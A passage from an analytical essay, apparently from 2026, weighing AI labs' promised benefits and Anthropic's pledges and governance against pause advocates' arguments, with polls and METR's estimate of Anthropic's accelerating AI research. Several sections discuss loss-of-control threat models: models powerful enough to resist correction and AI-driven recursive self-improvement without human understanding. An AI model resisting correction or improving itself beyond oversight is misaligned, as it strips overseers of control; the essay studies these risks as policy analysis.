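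Claude Corps serves Anthropic's interests as well as the nonprofits'. Fortune (2026) reported that each host nonprofit would get $10,000 and free Claude credits. Grants to 400 hosts would come to $4 million, less than 3% of the programme's total. Much of the rest pays fellows to help nonprofits adopt AI, and the credits introduce those nonprofits to Anthropic's product.

The promised share donations are much larger. If the company, its staff and its founders kept all these promises, they would give away about a sixth of Anthropic. The company matches employees' pledges, donating three shares for each one pledged by those who joined early. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion charge for the match in the third quarter, equal to 12% of revenue. No cash left the company, but each donated share slightly reduces other shareholders' stakes. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*,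 described the scheme as a cost to investors and a coming fortune for nonprofits.

The Public Benefit Fund is less independent than its name suggests, because Anthropic owns it outright. Anthropic can add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly. American private foundations must distribute about 5% of their assets a year, but this rule doesn't apply to a subsidiary of this kind. If it did, the fund would have to give away roughly $3.5 billion a year, far more than Anthropic's cash programmes.

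The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) connects it to Amodei's fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". There is some reason to think he means it. The physicist Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls that he and Amodei got to know each other as students while discussing which charities do the most good (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that the new wealth was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. Whether it does will depend on thousands of donors, many of whom may care more about AI safety or animals.

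These gifts could give Anthropic a better claim to counterfactual impact than its cancer research does. Without Anthropic, its customers would have bought a rival's models, and the rival's owners might have kept the profits. In that case, if a billion dollars of the gifts went to fighting malaria, poor people would benefit partly because Anthropic exists. But the money would do the same good if it came from selling any other product. The gifts are a reason for Anthropic to be rich instead of a less generous lab, and they have no bearing on whether anyone should be building frontier AI so soon.

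The gifts also depend on Anthropic's continued growth. Canelakes calculates that the fund, the staff pledges and the match lost about $12 billion in value between the first day of trading and the following Monday. If Anthropic decided to slow down and this worried investors, the donations would shrink, so everyone who hopes for a grant has a reason to want Anthropic to speed up.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

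OpenAI has explicitly reserved more money for disease than Anthropic has. When Taylor announced OpenAI's new structure in October 2025, the nonprofit committed $25 billion to two purposes: health and curing diseases, and protecting society against AI's risks. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over a year for all its causes, two and a half times Anthropic's three cash commitments combined. At that pace, though, $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit also has more power than Anthropic's fund, because it controls the company instead of belonging to it.

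Google DeepMind has delivered more than Anthropic or OpenAI while promising less. Alphabet doesn't publish DeepMind's revenue separately, so outsiders can't compare its income with its programmes in the same way. But AlphaFold's free database has helped researchers in both poor and rich countries, and neither of the other two labs has given biology anything as widely useful. The most money for curing disease is in Isomorphic Labs, whose investors want a return.

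### Can coding pay for cures?

The labs can reasonably explain why what they sell doesn't match what they promise. Askell and colleagues write that commercial success funds Anthropic's research and increases its influence, so revenue from coding today could pay for work on medicine later. General models can also help science indirectly, without a product made for biologists.

The second part of this answer already has some support, because scientists used Claude Code, a tool for programmers, on the cancer therapy. Modern biology involves so much data that biologists who program better often do better biology. However, OpenAI's and Google's general models can also write a laboratory's code, so Anthropic adds to this benefit only to the extent that Claude is better, cheaper or safer.

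The funding argument is weaker because Anthropic isn't short of money. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale then raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists existing owners as selling only 3% of the shares on offer, so nearly all of that money went to the company. Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion, about a twentieth of Anthropic's September total, so Anthropic could pay for a drug company of that size now. If Anthropic is waiting for something, it is more likely to be better models than more revenue.

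That may be a sensible plan. If a much stronger Claude could do a decade's biology in a year, it would be right to buy computing power first, and spending heavily on today's version would be a waste. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus this way, as a business plan built on AI that improves AI. But a company can give the same reason for waiting every year, since a stronger model will always be coming. The argument is convincing only if some results could show it to be wrong.

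Drug trials are the best place to look for the promised benefits. A partner such as Bristol Myers Squibb runs many drug programmes and could compare those that use Claude with similar ones that don't, measuring how long each takes to reach human trials. Success rates will take longer to judge. At the usual pass rates, 20 candidates would yield about one medicine. If Claude doubled the rate, they would yield two or three, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

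Anthropic could provide evidence sooner by announcing now what it would charge for a muscular dystrophy drug and whether it would let other manufacturers make cheap copies for poor countries. Such a promise would be easy to make before the drug exists, but it would be worth having because breaking it would do the company great harm.

Access is even easier to measure because Anthropic already tracks where people use Claude. If it cut prices in poor countries and their share of use rose towards their share of the world's population, people there would be getting some of the benefit without waiting for a drug. But a popular chatbot might not improve anybody's health or income, so clinics and schools with Claude would also have to do better than similar ones without it.

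If instead Anthropic's revenue grows tenfold by 2030 while its work on medicine remains a few partnerships and the fund still has no timetable, the revenue from coding will have paid mainly for more computers.

### What Anthropic's legal form requires

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this form allows a board to pursue all three aims at once.

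The law doesn't rank the interests that directors must balance or set a minimum for any of them. Directors could spend a tenth of revenue on neglected diseases, or nothing, and defend either choice as a fair balance. The charter doesn't mention cures or poverty, so a board could satisfy it by building a careful coding assistant. The original 2021 wording, which Willison (2026) found in the company's Delaware filings, was broader but no easier to enforce. In it, the company promised AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

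Patients and poor countries have no way to complain if the balance goes against them. Anthropic points out that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so the main ways of holding a board to account push it towards shareholders' financial interests. Willison adds that a PBC doesn't have to file the yearly public documents that American nonprofits send to the tax authorities. Delaware law requires only a report to shareholders, at least every two years, on how the company has promoted its public benefit.

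Anthropic's founders acknowledged to investors, in a passage that Turner quotes, that encouraging AI's good side effects and preventing its bad ones is "to some degree in tension" with what normally drives a for-profit business. Their main remedy is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

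This is a real power, and few companies have given anything like it to outsiders. A board chosen by the trustees could delay a model or pay for an unprofitable drug. But the trustees don't choose projects themselves, and nothing obliges them to choose directors who care about malaria. Anthropic describes the four trustees, who include the former central banker Ben Bernanke, as experienced in global health, national security, law, policy and economics. The prospectus also promises expertise in AI safety, which isn't on that list. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

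The seven founders keep most of the remaining control. A single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz reports that together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. To keep a say in that vote, each founder needs to hold only 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the time of the sale, so they could honour their pledge to give away 80% and still run the company. If enough of them leave, power passes to the Trust. Until then, the founders will mostly decide how much of Anthropic's money goes to the benefits Amodei described.

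## What do pause advocates say to the promise of benefits?

People who want to pause AI mostly agree with the labs that it could cure diseases and reduce poverty, but they deny that these benefits are a reason to build more capable AI now.

### What the main groups want

PauseAI, a campaign group that began in 2023, says in its FAQ that it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", and adds that China would have to sign too. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which quotes the FAQ, calls PauseAI the most extreme of the organisations that want to pause AI, but even PauseAI's main demand isn't that America stop alone. Some campaigners would also accept a pause by America alone, because they think foreign labs copy American research and would slow down without it.

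The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for about twenty years. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, put their conclusion in the title of a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe nobody could control a superintelligence made with anything like current methods, so a careful lab would be no safer than a careless one. MIRI wants the United States and China to lead an agreement that limits the size of training runs and tracks AI chips.

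The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the March 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause training stronger models for six months. FLI now wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. The ban would still allow weaker AI to improve.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published a plan in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make labs more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the plan with five others, used to work at OpenAI.

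### Cures can come later, but some patients can't wait

Kokotajlo told Axios that a delay "gives society more time to prepare" and to solve the problems that superintelligence would bring. A cure delayed from 2035 to 2045 still helps everyone who falls ill after 2045, but nobody gets it if AI kills everyone in 2035. A society that has waited too long can also start building again, while one that has lost control of its AI may never regain it.

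The labs' best reply is that millions of people would die during a delay, before they could benefit from AI. Without the delay, AI might save many of them, though not all.

The strength of this reply depends on the size of the risk. If only people alive today count, a ten-year delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 7 percentage points, under the assumptions used earlier for Hassabis's slower path. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). If the risk were exactly 10%, ten years of safety work would have to remove about 70% of it, which is demanding but not absurd.

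Nolan also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. With a risk that low, a ten-year delay would harm people alive today more than it helped them, even if it made AI perfectly safe. Only someone who also cares about later generations would still choose to wait.

Another worry is that a temporary pause might never end. FLI's conditions for lifting its ban would be hard to meet, since some scientists will probably always disagree and frightened voters may not change their minds. The AI Futures Project partly avoids this problem by naming a year.

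### What people would have to give up

During a pause, people could keep the models they already have. In 2023 that would have meant chatbots that made many elementary mistakes, but in December 2026 it would mean models that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and that drug companies already use. Many of AI's benefits would continue to spread during a pause, because hospitals, schools and governments take years to learn to use a new tool.

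Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs FLI, goes further in his 2025 essay "Keep the Future Human". He wants to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence but to keep developing what he calls Tool AI. In his view the danger comes from combining three properties in one system:

- autonomy, the ability to act for a long time without supervision
- generality, the ability to do many kinds of task
- intelligence, in the sense of matching or beating experts at those tasks

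A system with one or two of these can be very useful and still leave people in charge. AlphaFold is far better than any person at its one task, but it can't do anything else. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on roads. Aguirre would enforce the boundary mainly by limiting computing power, with a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations for training a model. That is a hundred times the threshold at which Anthropic's June proposal would require outside tests.

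Amodei's virtual biologist would need all three properties, so Aguirre's proposal would prohibit the system Amodei expects to speed up biology. Anthropic also admits that Claude isn't yet good enough to fulfil AI's potential in medicine, so keeping today's general models wouldn't be a full substitute.

Aguirre can answer that people would still get many of the cures, only later. Narrow systems have already predicted protein structures and helped design drugs now in trials, and human scientists can supply the judgement that such systems lack. Nobody knows what share of the promised cures would come this way. The labs rarely try to estimate it, although their argument for general AI depends on it being small.

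His boundary has practical problems too. Computing power is a rough measure of danger, because better methods let developers build equally capable systems with smaller training runs. A regulator would have to keep lowering the ceiling. Narrow AI can also be dangerous in the wrong hands, since software that designs useful proteins might help someone design a toxin. But it wouldn't pursue aims of its own, so it would avoid much of the risk of people losing control of it.

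### Could a lab that cured cancer control its AI?

Benefit visions assume that people have the AI under control. MIRI objects that a lab can learn to build the system long before it learns to control it, and no number of cures would show that the lab has control. A computer can check every line of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but researchers have no comparable way to check what a model will do once it is powerful enough to resist correction.

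Anthropic's own staff provide some of the best support for this. According to Nolan, Hubinger said that Anthropic still lacks a plan for aligning superintelligence and that it is not clearly on course to produce one. Samuel Marks, the head of the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic respond that more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better, although the consequences are worse when they don't. This helps customers, who care about everyday behavior, but it is less reassuring about catastrophe, because a single failure could cause one.

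They also hope that stronger AI will work out how to make its successors safe. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, repeated this idea in September, while warning that a race to recursive self-improvement would be risky. The plan could work, since AI is now good at research whose results people can check. But people would have to trust an AI's safety research before they knew the AI was safe, and bad safety research may be hard to spot.

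MIRI's leaders say that nobody now knows how to build safe superintelligence, though they don't claim it will always be impossible. They disagree with Amodei mainly about whether labs will learn how before they build something they can't control.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a social media post that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

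The word "our" raises an objection about who bears the risk, which applies however large the benefits are. A patient who chooses dangerous surgery accepts the risk for himself, but a lab that builds superintelligence accepts it for eight billion people, nearly all of whom have had no say. Everyone shares the danger, while the lab will also earn a fortune if the AI cures cancer.

One reply is that nobody consents to a delay either. Someone who dies in 2034 of a disease that AI could have cured won't have voted for a pause. Any decision will impose something on people who didn't agree to it, so consent can't mean that everyone must agree. But it still matters who decides, and elected governments have a stronger claim to decide than a few companies do.

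Amodei offers a better reply in his November essay. He wants governments to be able to block a model's release, training, or use inside the company if the model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. That would answer much of Coxon's complaint in the United States, but people in other countries would still have no vote. Development would also continue unless an official stopped it, whereas FLI would require public support first.

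Coxon also criticized the participation argument. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. He asked researchers whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or demand different conditions. Marks similarly said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

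Amodei concedes that leading the field speeds it up, but says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Those sacrifices don't remove the pressure each new lab puts on the others.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised Coxon's post for offering no documents, no examples of negligence and no proposed law. Those omissions would be a serious weakness if Coxon had accused someone of secret misconduct, but he was objecting to the companies' open plan to build self-improving AI, which can be shown without leaked documents. Forlini does credit him for giving up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, just before they would have become easy to sell. That is strong evidence that he meant what he wrote, but he could still be wrong about the risk.

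People viewed the post more than 150 million times within two days. Jan Leike's similar message on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg warns that a claim can spread just because many people are repeating it, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more credible than Leike. Glover thought that an obscure scientist who refused a weapons job would influence almost nobody, but Coxon's audience shows that this isn't always true.

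### The break with Anthropic's old allies

For most of its history, Anthropic had the support of people who worked on AI safety, but several of them openly broke with it as it prepared to sell shares. Steven Adler, who now helps run a group that writes safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

Coxon and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) described complaints ranging from a financial bubble to labs using models they can't control to do research. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reported that police arrested about four people for blocking the doors, including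 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group Stop AI.

Amodei partly agrees with the protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him calling it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI build its own successors without human intervention or understanding. But he thinks the term "recursive self-improvement" also covers harmless work, such as using a model to write code that filters data. He would therefore limit the speed of the process instead of banning it, by making labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

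People within the labs are also split. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the signers. Many people who build frontier AI evidently want somebody to slow them all down, though wanting such tools doesn't mean they want to stop now.

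### Would a pause work?

In November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and his fear of authoritarian states is relevant to both claims. If China kept building after the democracies stopped, a pause would not prevent superintelligence and would leave its development to a government he distrusts.

PauseAI replies that this is an argument against stopping alone, whereas it wants a treaty. That is a fair answer if China would sign and keep such a treaty. If it wouldn't, PauseAI can only campaign for a pause. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that President Trump makes the same objection as Amodei but also applies it to slowing down.

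Enforcing a pause is easier to imagine than agreeing to one. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and the buildings that house them use enormous amounts of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and monitor the buildings, much as they account for nuclear material. Enforcement would become harder as better training methods reduced the number of chips needed. Some critics also worry that the authority needed to police computing everywhere would have too much power.

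In March 2026, the group Stop the AI Race marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It asked their chief executives to commit publicly to a conditional pause, meaning that each would stop if the others did. Its organiser, Michael Trazzi, said, "Once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause, I think we can enforce" it (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). He assumes the labs have already agreed, which is the hardest part. Still, a willing lab gives up very little by making the promise, because it would not have to fall behind the others. Hassabis had already said in January that he thought he would support a pause if everyone else did.

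Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 because researchers had only weak models to study, but by his own account that objection no longer applies. Pause advocates can add that governments could have used a pause to write treaties and learn to track chips, neither of which requires a dangerous model.

*AI pause will likely backfire*, by contrast, argues that almost all the risk of catastrophe comes from sudden jumps in ability, which leave people less time to see what an AI is doing and correct it. A pause could cause such a jump, because chips and ideas would accumulate while labs waited, and labs could take several steps at once when it ended.

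Advocates answer that this objection applies to a pause that ends too early, and theirs would last until researchers knew how to control stronger AI. But a treaty can collapse before then. The danger would be smaller if the treaty also limited the supply of chips, or let labs increase the size of training runs only a little each year once they restarted. The objection still applies to a pause without such measures.

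### Why the AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown must last for years

The day after Amodei published his November essay, Eli Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project. Amodei had written that the right choices could make AI's risks "very small". Lifland disagrees about what that would take:

1. Researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.
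2. Making the risk very small therefore requires many years of slowdown.
3. America's lead over China is nowhere near that long.
4. So the United States probably can't make the risk very small without an agreement with China.

He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. This would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries would then try very hard to negotiate a long slowdown. If China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume work as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

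Lifland estimates how much Amodei's own measures would delay advanced AI. He assumes that the 60-to-90-day waiting period begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he considers a generous assumption. His median estimates are that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later than otherwise, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. The uncertainty is wide, but even if the delays were three times as long, the waiting period would add about a year, and Lifland thinks the world needs many years.

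His conclusion depends heavily on the first step, which is an expert's judgement and doesn't come from his model. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence supports that judgement, as does the lack of any accepted way to test whether a model would stay under control once it was much more capable than its testers. But research can speed up suddenly, as it has in mathematics, where a forecaster in 2024 might have expected the Riemann hypothesis to stay open for decades.

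The two men may also mean different things by success. If another two years cut the risk from 20% to 5%, Amodei would be right that the time had greatly reduced it, and Lifland would be right that it still wasn't very small. Amodei hasn't said what level of risk he would accept.

Under Lifland's plan, American labs would pause first while diplomats talk, but each month of pausing uses up some of the labs' lead, and his fallback depends on having some left. A government that tried this would need to set a deadline for the talks, and China would have a reason to keep talking until the deadline passed.

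Lifland supports much of what Amodei wants in the meantime, including mandatory testing and independent evaluators inside the labs. He expects bitter arguments over any government power to block a model, because nobody can measure the risks well. He would still rather have those arguments than trust companies to weigh "the risks and benefits of their own activities". The same distrust applies to labs' visions of AI's benefits, since a lab that estimates how much good its model will do is judging its own product.

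### Facts and values

Much of the dispute is about facts, and evidence could narrow it.

| Question | Amodei | Pause advocates | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the risk? | Very small if people make the right choices | Large without years more work, and close to certain death in MIRI's view | Whether alignment methods keep working as models get stronger |
| How long does safety research need? | An extra year or two would help greatly | Many years | A plan for superintelligence that outside experts accept |
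| Would China agree to slow down? | Doubtful, though worth some effort | Likely enough that America should try first | Serious negotiations |
| Could narrow AI deliver the cures? | Not nearly as fast | Many of them | The record of specialised systems in drug trials |

Even if both sides agreed on every row, they would still have other differences. A person who counts only those alive today will accept more risk for earlier cures than one who also counts future generations. Some people think it is wrong to expose others to a risk of death without their consent, however large the expected gain. The sides also disagree about who must prove their case. Pause advocates want developers to show that a system is safe before they build it, as drug companies must before they sell a medicine. Amodei would let development continue unless tests or a regulator found a reason to stop it.

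People who agree about the risk of AI can still make different choices about working at an AI lab. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct" that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger still leads a safety team there. They may disagree about whether Anthropic makes the outcome better, a factual question that nobody can easily test. Or they may disagree about whether a person should help build something that could kill everyone, even to make it safer.

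### Would the public trade speed for safety?

Surveys can't settle whether a pause is wise, but they are relevant to the complaint about consent. They suggest that Americans see the benefits of advanced AI but don't want companies to build it under present conditions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for FLI, asked about "expert-level AI" that could work independently and match skilled people at a wide range of tasks. Most respondents (83%) said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop it. Yet 56% thought that nobody should ever build it, or that developers should first confirm that it was safe and controllable.

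A smaller share, 58%, thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build "superhuman AI". This promise is larger, so some people may have found it less believable or less attractive.

Other pollsters have asked people to choose between speed and something else. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reported a Gallup survey on safety rules, and Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) covered one on delayed breakthroughs. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) dealt with falling behind China. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested a ban against two alternatives. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, asked only about the pace of AI development.

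| Survey | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keeping rules for safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Axios, May 2025 | Creating AI slowly and getting it right the first time, "even if that delays breakthroughs", or quickly despite mistakes | 77% to 23% |
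| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if China might take the lead, or lighter rules | A majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |

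The AI Policy Institute's two results show that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. A ban was far more popular than no regulation but far less popular than mandatory standards. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), found that 64% would like an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. That finding calls for caution because the survey didn't make people choose between a pause and strict rules, and even more of them, 73%, supported slow and heavily regulated development. FLI campaigns for limits on AI, and the AI Policy Institute recruited its respondents from opt-in panels, though other pollsters' results point the same way.

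The question about delayed breakthroughs is closest to the one raised by visions of AI's benefits, but its terms are vague. A "breakthrough" could be a better phone or a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and a "mistake" could be a wrong answer or a catastrophe. People might answer differently if a pollster asked whether they would accept a ten-year delay in a cure for a parent's cancer in return for a lower chance of extinction.

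CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans in the network's September poll wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. That seems closer to Amodei's pacing than to PauseAI's treaty. But 82% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they control it. If Hubinger is right that Anthropic isn't clearly on track to do that, a government that followed this rule would have to stop the labs before they built such AI, which would in effect be a pause.

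## Do benefit visions legitimise the acceleration their authors warn against?

Legitimising fast AI development means making it seem acceptable to people who could slow it. Investors could withhold money, researchers could turn down jobs, governments could restrict training, and a lab's staff could refuse to do the work. A benefit vision legitimises acceleration only if some of these people would have resisted more without the vision.

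The effect of benefit visions is hard to observe because profits and rivalry also motivate people to speed up AI development. Someone who buys Anthropic's shares after reading about cures for cancer may just expect the price to rise. The most useful evidence comes from cases where these motives can be told apart, such as a lab that raises money without publishing a vision, or an employee who cites the benefits as a reason for a decision.

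### Who could slow a lab, and what persuades them not to

Investors don't need a published vision, as Safe Superintelligence's fundraising shows, though Sutskever's reputation makes it an unusual case. It is harder to tell what persuades Anthropic's investors, because its vision and its profits overlap. Karpf notes that before the share sale, the company was boasting of a $30 trillion "total addressable market", meaning all the sales it could compete for. AI could be worth that much only if it did a vast amount of useful work, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease would be a product as well as a benefit to humanity. Prices might help to separate the effects of the vision and the profits. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% on news of its slower third-quarter growth. If investors also marked it up after a hopeful essay that contained no business news,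 that would suggest visions influence them.

In his November essay, Amodei gives Anthropic's responsible practices much of the credit for attracting recruits. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite such a practice because they think it will help them fit in. The same doubt would apply to a candidate who talked about curing disease.

Amodei's career is a clearer example of hope drawing someone into AI. He started as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, and moved to AI in 2014 because he came to believe it would eventually be the best way to speed up that work. He formed this belief by watching the technology improve, not by reading a company's essay, so his case shows that AI's benefits can motivate people but not that published visions of them do.

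Governments seem to have been motivated by concerns other than the labs' visions of AI's benefits. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes two main obstacles to slowing down in the United States: roughly 40% of the stock market depends on optimism about AI, and policymakers fear losing the lead to China. American officials had been restricting chip sales to China since 2022, two years before Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", which urged democracies to build AI quickly and stay ahead.

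The essay also did not protect Anthropic when officials became worried. In April 2026 the company revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios reports that this prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. The administration was responding to what the models could do, and the essay's detailed account of future cures made no visible difference.

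Lab staff provide the clearest evidence that the benefits matter. In July an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy signed a statement asking for ways to slow AI down, but for him the benefits limit how long a slowdown should last. He then reassured followers who wanted faster progress that he stood with them "on the side of eliminating death and disease", and promised to fight to make sure that "we don't pause forever" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

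Most of the other signers Mowshowitz quotes give different reasons for the speed of development. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, writes that the race continues because no one is willing to stop alone. Coxon and Marks said much the same about Anthropic. Many employees also own shares in their companies, which gives them a reason to keep going that they are less likely to mention in public.

### Being ahead "also accelerates the field"

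Safety-focused labs can speed up AI by being good at building it, whatever effect their visions have. Amodei concedes this in his November essay. He thinks the race to the top works best for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension that Anthropic has handled imperfectly, though he thinks the company's record supports the strategy.

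He adds in a footnote that a company can still improve its rivals' behaviour without leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues that if a lab can raise standards from second place, being first needs its own justification. He describes Anthropic as racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which leads other companies to do both. That is a bad trade if, as he believes, even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence.

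How much Anthropic has sped up the field is partly a question of fact. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, which probably slowed the field slightly but didn't prevent a race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

By 2026 Anthropic was setting the pace of AI progress. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated that the preview version of Claude Mythos made more than eight months of progress, measured by the previous trend, in two months. The analysis also suggests reasons for caution. Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of computing power, in which case later models could return to a slower pace, and it may tune its models to the benchmarks it uses itself.

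METR has since produced better evidence about Anthropic's speed. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company between August and October, reviewing data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

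The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Lorica notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's explanations that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Most of the benchmark problems have clear answers, so messier work may be speeding up less.

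Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable precaution for a company that fears a race, but a company protecting its trade secrets would do the same.

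Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models.

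Karpf warned in September, before METR published its findings, that evaluators inside Anthropic would either apply for jobs there or be "utterly outmatched". That METR was willing to contradict the company in public is evidence against the first worry. The redactions partly support the second, since Anthropic still decided what everyone else could see.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the acceleration comes from AI doing research. METR's tentative estimate is about 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power to test their ideas. He uses a model in which

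**software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45**

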